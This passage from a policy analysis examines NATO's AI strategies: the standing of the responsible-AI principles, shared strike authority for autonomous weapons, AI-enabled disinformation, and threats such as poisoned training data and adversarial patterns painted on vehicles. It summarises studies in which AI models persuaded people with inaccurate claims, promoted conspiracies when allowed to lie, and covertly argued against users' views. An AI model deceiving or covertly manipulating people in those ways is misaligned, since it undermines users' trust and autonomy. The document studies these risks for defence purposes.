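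According to the International Centre for Defence and Security, or ICDS (2026), this reveals a cultural gap between the United States, which increasingly rejects regulatory constraints, and Europeans, who care more about integrating AI safely, transparently and accountably. The think tank also points out that Allied cohesion on AI had depended on American leadership.

GAO's review suggests that more of the old policy remains in place than this account implies. The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles in 2020, and its 2022 plan lists 64 lines of effort for applying them. As of January 2026, Pentagon guidance still assigned responsibility for this work to its chief digital and AI officer and to the armed services and agencies. GAO mostly criticized the execution. It recommended that the officer define roles in the forum that handles responsible-AI problems, decide how often it should meet,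 and address staffing needs. In August 2025, the Pentagon had moved the officer down a level, from reporting to the deputy secretary to an under secretary.

Both accounts can be right. The US principles formally remain in force, but the political pressure is for speed, and the office that applies them seems to have lost some standing. Of NATO's six principles, lawfulness is probably the least at risk, because the US strategy still refers to lawful uses. Explainability and bias mitigation look more at risk because they take time and money and the law does not always require them. A European government that buys an American system would be wise to ask for its test records instead of assuming that it was built to the shared principles.

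### Who may authorise a strike

The principles are least helpful on authority. The revised summary does not mention autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. NATO had covered them in its Autonomy Implementation Plan of October 2022. In the plan's public summary, NATO applied the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI. It also said it would align with guiding principles that states had endorsed in 2019 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The 2019 principles confirm that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons. The plan also aimed for Allies to deploy systems together and "effectively manage different levels of autonomy".

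The plan's summary does not explain what should happen when Allies allow different levels. Oktenli (2026) argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has standardised its machines but not the authority under which they act.

Suppose one Ally's radar finds a missile launcher and passes the position to another Ally's armed drone. The first Ally requires a person to approve every strike, while the second lets the drone attack by itself within an area a commander has already approved. Both could claim to exercise "appropriate" judgment, as the principles require. If the drone hits a civilian lorry, Oktenli sees three parties that could be responsible: the country that operated the drone, the country whose sensors supplied the target, and the commander who set the threshold on the shared network. NATO has not decided in advance which of them would be.

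Oktenli's evidence that Allies differ comes from Germany and the United States. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control. US policy allows lethal autonomous weapons with "appropriate levels of human judgment", a deliberately flexible phrase. The positions differ, but the contrast is easy to overstate, because the German coalition has since left office and a weapon under loose human supervision might satisfy both texts. The European Union's defence fund has a rule similar to Germany's position, requiring meaningful human control in projects on autonomous weapons, according to CMS's *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026). The United States rejects the phrase "meaningful human control".

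Governments have long restricted what their troops may do on joint NATO missions, and commanders plan around those restrictions. Oktenli argues that commanders can plan around national restrictions on AI only if they have time to decide, and that highly autonomous systems are meant to act faster than that. The argument is persuasive for air defence and drone swarms, but less so for a strike that a headquarters plans over several hours. Oktenli accepts that the problem is not yet a crisis.

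Members of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a forum of national legislators separate from NATO, want an international convention on autonomous weapons. Oktenli proposes a measure Allies could adopt sooner, in which each would state its threshold in machine-readable form and a shared system would apply the strictest one and log it. Allies would also practise handling disagreements in exercises.

In the example, the drone would have to wait for a person because the radar's owner requires one. That would keep the radar's owner from taking part in a strike its own rules forbid. But it would let one government slow down everyone on the network, and an Ally under attack might respond by disconnecting its weapons from the shared system. Rules of engagement are also hard to reduce to a single setting, since the same government may allow more autonomy against incoming missiles than against vehicles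 near a town. Allies would probably have to agree on thresholds for each type of mission well before they connected their systems.

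## Disinformation and other hostile uses of AI

Connecting Allied systems also gives an attacker more to gain. If a hostile state tampers with the data behind one country's image classifier, the errors may reach every Ally that receives its reports. In its two AI strategies, NATO deals with this danger and with two others that are easy to confuse with it:

- attacks on Allied AI systems, such as slipping mislabelled pictures into the data from which a model learns to recognise tanks;
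- disinformation about military AI, such as an invented story that an Ally's drones have started choosing their own targets;
- disinformation made or spread with AI, such as a forged recording of a prime minister ordering a retreat.

The 2021 summary covers attacks on AI systems and disinformation about military AI. Disinformation made with AI appears only in the 2024 summary. Tampered data is mainly a problem for engineers, and a false story about drones is mainly a problem for press officers. A forged recording may require both engineers and press officers, along with the police and election officials.

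### What NATO named for the first time

When NATO released the revised strategy, it said the text identified AI-enabled disinformation, information operations and gender-based violence as concerns "for the first time". The public summaries support this claim if it is read narrowly. In 2021 NATO had already warned that hostile actors might use disinformation about AI to make the public distrust its military use, but that warning did not cover disinformation produced with AI.

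The 2021 aim of guarding against "malicious use" was broad enough to include AI-made disinformation, so in 2024 NATO may mostly have been naming an existing worry. The unpublished 2021 text may also have named it. Breaking Defense fairly called the 2024 passage more detailed and dire than its predecessor, but the 2021 passage was clearer about who should act. Allies would counter the disinformation, using strategic communications (planned public messaging) where appropriate, and NATO would support them. In the 2024 passage, NATO only warns of possible "profound implications for the Alliance".

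The change from "malicious" to "adversarial" use may also matter, although neither summary defines its term. "Malicious" describes anyone's intent to do harm, while "adversarial" suggests an opponent of the Alliance. If a criminal clones a soldier's voice to steal money from the soldier's family, that use is malicious, but it is unclear whether NATO would call it adversarial.

### The disinformation paragraph

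The 2024 paragraph names four threats, including disinformation and information operations. Disinformation is false information spread to deceive. An information operation is a coordinated attempt to influence what people think or do, and it may use true material, such as genuine emails stolen and released a week before a vote.

The "weaponization of gendered narratives" means exploiting beliefs about men and women in a hostile campaign. Fake accounts might claim that an army has grown weak because it promotes women, or that a female defence minister is too emotional to handle a crisis. Technology-facilitated gender-based violence is the use of digital tools to abuse people because of their gender. Someone might make a fake sexual video of a female officer and send it to her unit. It would harm her even if nobody believed it was real, and it could drive her and other women out of the service.

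In this paragraph, NATO describes only information operations as "AI-enabled", although its press release also used the term for disinformation. The difference matters a little, because much of what the paragraph describes also happens without AI.

It then lists four possible effects. NATO gives no examples, so these are hypothetical:

- Changing the outcome of elections: an invented audio clip, in which a candidate discusses buying votes, appears two days before polling.
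- Sowing division and confusion across the Alliance: a forged diplomatic cable suggests that one Ally plans to abandon another, and both governments spend a day denying it.
- Demobilising and demoralising societies and armed forces during a conflict: reservists receive a message in their commander's cloned voice telling them to stay at home.
- Lowering trust in institutions: after several fake evacuation alerts, residents ignore a real one.

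The message to reservists is clearly a military matter, and the fake evacuation alerts could become one in wartime. Elections, however, are the responsibility of national governments, so a military alliance has to be careful about how it gets involved in them.

### Attacks on Allied AI systems

In 2021 NATO expected some states and other actors to exploit defects in Allied AI. In line with the reliability principle, Allies were to protect their systems from interference, manipulation and sabotage, partly by using AI in cyber defence. NATO called for security certification requirements, with threat analysis and audits that would "stress-test" AI. For example, a friendly team might paint confusing patterns on a lorry or slip wrong labels into the training images to see whether a vehicle classifier still works. NATO also warned that AI could create weaknesses in critical infrastructure and civil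 preparedness.

The corresponding heading in the 2024 summary still commits NATO to minimising adversarial interference, but the three paragraphs under it cover safety and international norms, disinformation, and foresight, not security certification or stress tests. This omission does not mean that NATO dropped these commitments, because the 2021 strategy remains current, the revised aims still include protecting Allied AI, and other paragraphs of the 2024 summary cover testing and certification.

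Kunertova argues that military AI's vulnerabilities are not fundamentally different from existing cyber risks. Spies can steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, much as they steal other secrets. But the consequences differ, because once commanders rely on AI, interference with it may impair NATO's ability to see, decide and act under pressure.

The experts in Kunertova's study thought the most likely attacks were blinding the sensors on reconnaissance platforms, confusing algorithms with misinformation, damaging undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They ranked people as the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power. For example, an officer who falls for a personalised phishing email can let an attacker into an otherwise well-protected network.

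These rankings come from interviews and a closed workshop, so they are informed opinion rather than a count of real attacks. The general argument is still persuasive. Armies used camouflage and decoys long before computers. But a pattern painted on a lorry can fool a classifier without anyone breaking into a network, and an ordinary cybersecurity audit would probably miss it. NATO's 2021 idea of audits tailored to AI is therefore useful even if Kunertova is right. Kunertova also notes that interference can be hard to tell from a system failure, so an Ally might repair a fault without realising that someone had caused it.

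The expected use of misinformation against algorithms makes it harder to distinguish disinformation from attacks on AI. Large numbers of fake posts about a riot could mislead both a town's residents and a headquarters that follows social media through Maven.

### How well AI persuades people

Two experiments published in 2026 help to judge how serious AI-made disinformation is, and at first sight they point in opposite directions.

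*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the work, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

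| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate test, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

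The advantage seems to come from volume. AI models wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. Models limited to human length and speed only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

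That last result is worrying for disinformation, because it suggests that people lose little persuasive power by lying. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with 3,996 Americans. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. However, later corrections reversed the increase, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. A hostile state could choose a model that refuses less often, so NATO should probably put more hope in corrections than in refusals.

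The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to a covert campaign. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

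Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert chatbot probably had less effect because it had few chances to argue, since people seldom bring up economic policy with a chatbot and don't have to keep talking about it when they do. The groups were random, so the difference was not due to unusually stubborn users in the covert group.

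The two experiments are therefore compatible. AI persuades well once it has someone's full attention, but a foreign government would struggle to get that attention. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) makes the same argument and adds that tailoring messages to individuals did little in an earlier study of more than 42,000 people. That finding weakens a common fear about targeted messaging. *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, the Institute for National Strategic Studies' commentary on a report by NATO's chief scientist, lists psychological targeting of small groups among the hostile techniques to worry about, along with deepfakes and swarms of automated accounts.

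Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. This is a useful warning against alarm, although a successful covert campaign would be designed to be hard to detect.

Neither experiment tested forged recordings, posts that spread from person to person, or a campaign by a foreign state. Both focused on whether people change their minds, whereas much of the 2024 paragraph is about confusion, fear and abuse. A fake order to reservists could do its damage within an hour without changing anyone's politics, so the fading of effects over several months is little comfort.

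### The policy on information threats

NATO's main response came on 18 October 2024, three months after the revised strategy, when defence ministers endorsed a common approach to information threats. NATO defines these as intentional, harmful, manipulative and coordinated activities, by states or others, that damage or could damage NATO and its members. The policy describes AI and deepfakes as technologies that could make such activities more effective.

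NATO divides its work against information threats into four tasks. NATO and Allies are to understand threats by monitoring and analysing them, prevent damage through early warning and public education, contain incidents by correcting false claims or naming the culprit, and recover by studying which weaknesses the attacker used. NATO uses AI for some of the monitoring. A task force set up in 2024 also detects, tracks and reports threats against the Alliance, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *The fight against information threats at NATO*.

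The 2024 policy mostly provides for shared analysis and coordination, which is less than some people wanted. Before the Washington summit, Bajraktari (2024) had urged NATO countries to adopt a collective-defence doctrine that treated the information ecosystem as a key front. In May 2025, two members of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly recommended in reports that NATO have a Centre for Democratic Resilience at its headquarters (NATO Parliamentary Assembly, *NATO Assembly calls for decisive action on cyberattacks and disinformation, stronger partnerships*, 2025). Three hypothetical cases show the policy's limits.

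If a foreign intelligence service released a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe two days before an election, this would fit both "adversarial use" and the definition of an information threat. NATO could warn other Allies, help trace the video and support a public statement about who made it. National authorities would have to inform voters, deal with the platforms and apply election law. They should probably also speak first, because a statement from the Alliance could look like campaigning if the candidate supported NATO and the main opponent did not.

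A domestic party might use AI to invent scenes of soldiers' funerals for an advertisement that argues for leaving NATO. The advertisement may be misleading, but it is a matter for national law on elections and advertising. NATO's definition does not clearly exclude it, because a party is a non-state actor and a withdrawal would affect the Alliance. The policy's commitment to free expression and a plurality of opinions is a better safeguard. In a factsheet, NATO (2024) adds that it concentrates on manipulative behaviour instead of content. The use of AI does not make a message hostile either. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that American campaigns were already experimenting with AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them.

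The hardest case is a foreign campaign that citizens pass on. For example, foreign-run accounts might invent a story that a NATO base has poisoned a town's water, and worried residents might share it. NATO's method requires analysts to look at the actor, behaviour, content, degree and effect. In this case, only the foreign accounts are coordinated and deceptive. NATO could expose them and publish what it knows about the base, while the local authorities should test the water and release the results.

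By then, the residents' posts may reach far more people than the original ones, and a military alliance can properly do little about them. The residents may also have real complaints about the base, which officials could be tempted to dismiss as foreign propaganda. Focusing on behaviour reduces this risk only if analysts can tell the foreign accounts from the local ones.

### Foresight and the language on gender

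In July 2024 NATO also promised more strategic foresight to protect against adversarial use of AI. Strategic foresight means studying possible futures, for instance by writing scenarios and planning a response to each.

By November 2026 NATO had a Strategic Foresight Analysis framework and an AI-assisted toolkit for its analysts. These cover information technology, including cyber defence, but their stated purpose is to find emerging technologies that could improve NATO's own capabilities. That is closer to technology scouting than to warning of hostile AI. Kunertova's study of how adversaries might counter NATO's AI and the chief scientist's 2025 report on cognitive warfare are closer to what the strategy promised. According to Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare 2026* (2026), the chief scientist's report treats effects on how people perceive, interpret, decide and act as the decisive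 ones in modern conflict. Such studies can inform policy, but they do not commit Allies to anything.

NATO repeated its language on gender after the summit, warning in its October 2024 policy that hostile actors exploit gender narratives and spread gendered disinformation to divide societies. The revised strategy's paragraph on the subject also remains in effect, at least formally.

It is less clear whether newer NATO texts still use this language. NATO's innovation page, updated on 30 November 2026, lists protection against adversarial use as an aim but mentions neither disinformation nor gender. The page is mainly about technology and procurement, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy. A report discussed at the NATO Parliamentary Assembly in May 2025 urged Allies to keep funding and supporting the related Women, Peace and Security agenda, a United Nations programme on women's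 role in conflict and peace, at a time when some countries were reviewing their priorities and budgets. The appeal suggests that support for the agenda had become less secure, but it does not show that NATO had stopped treating gendered disinformation as a threat.
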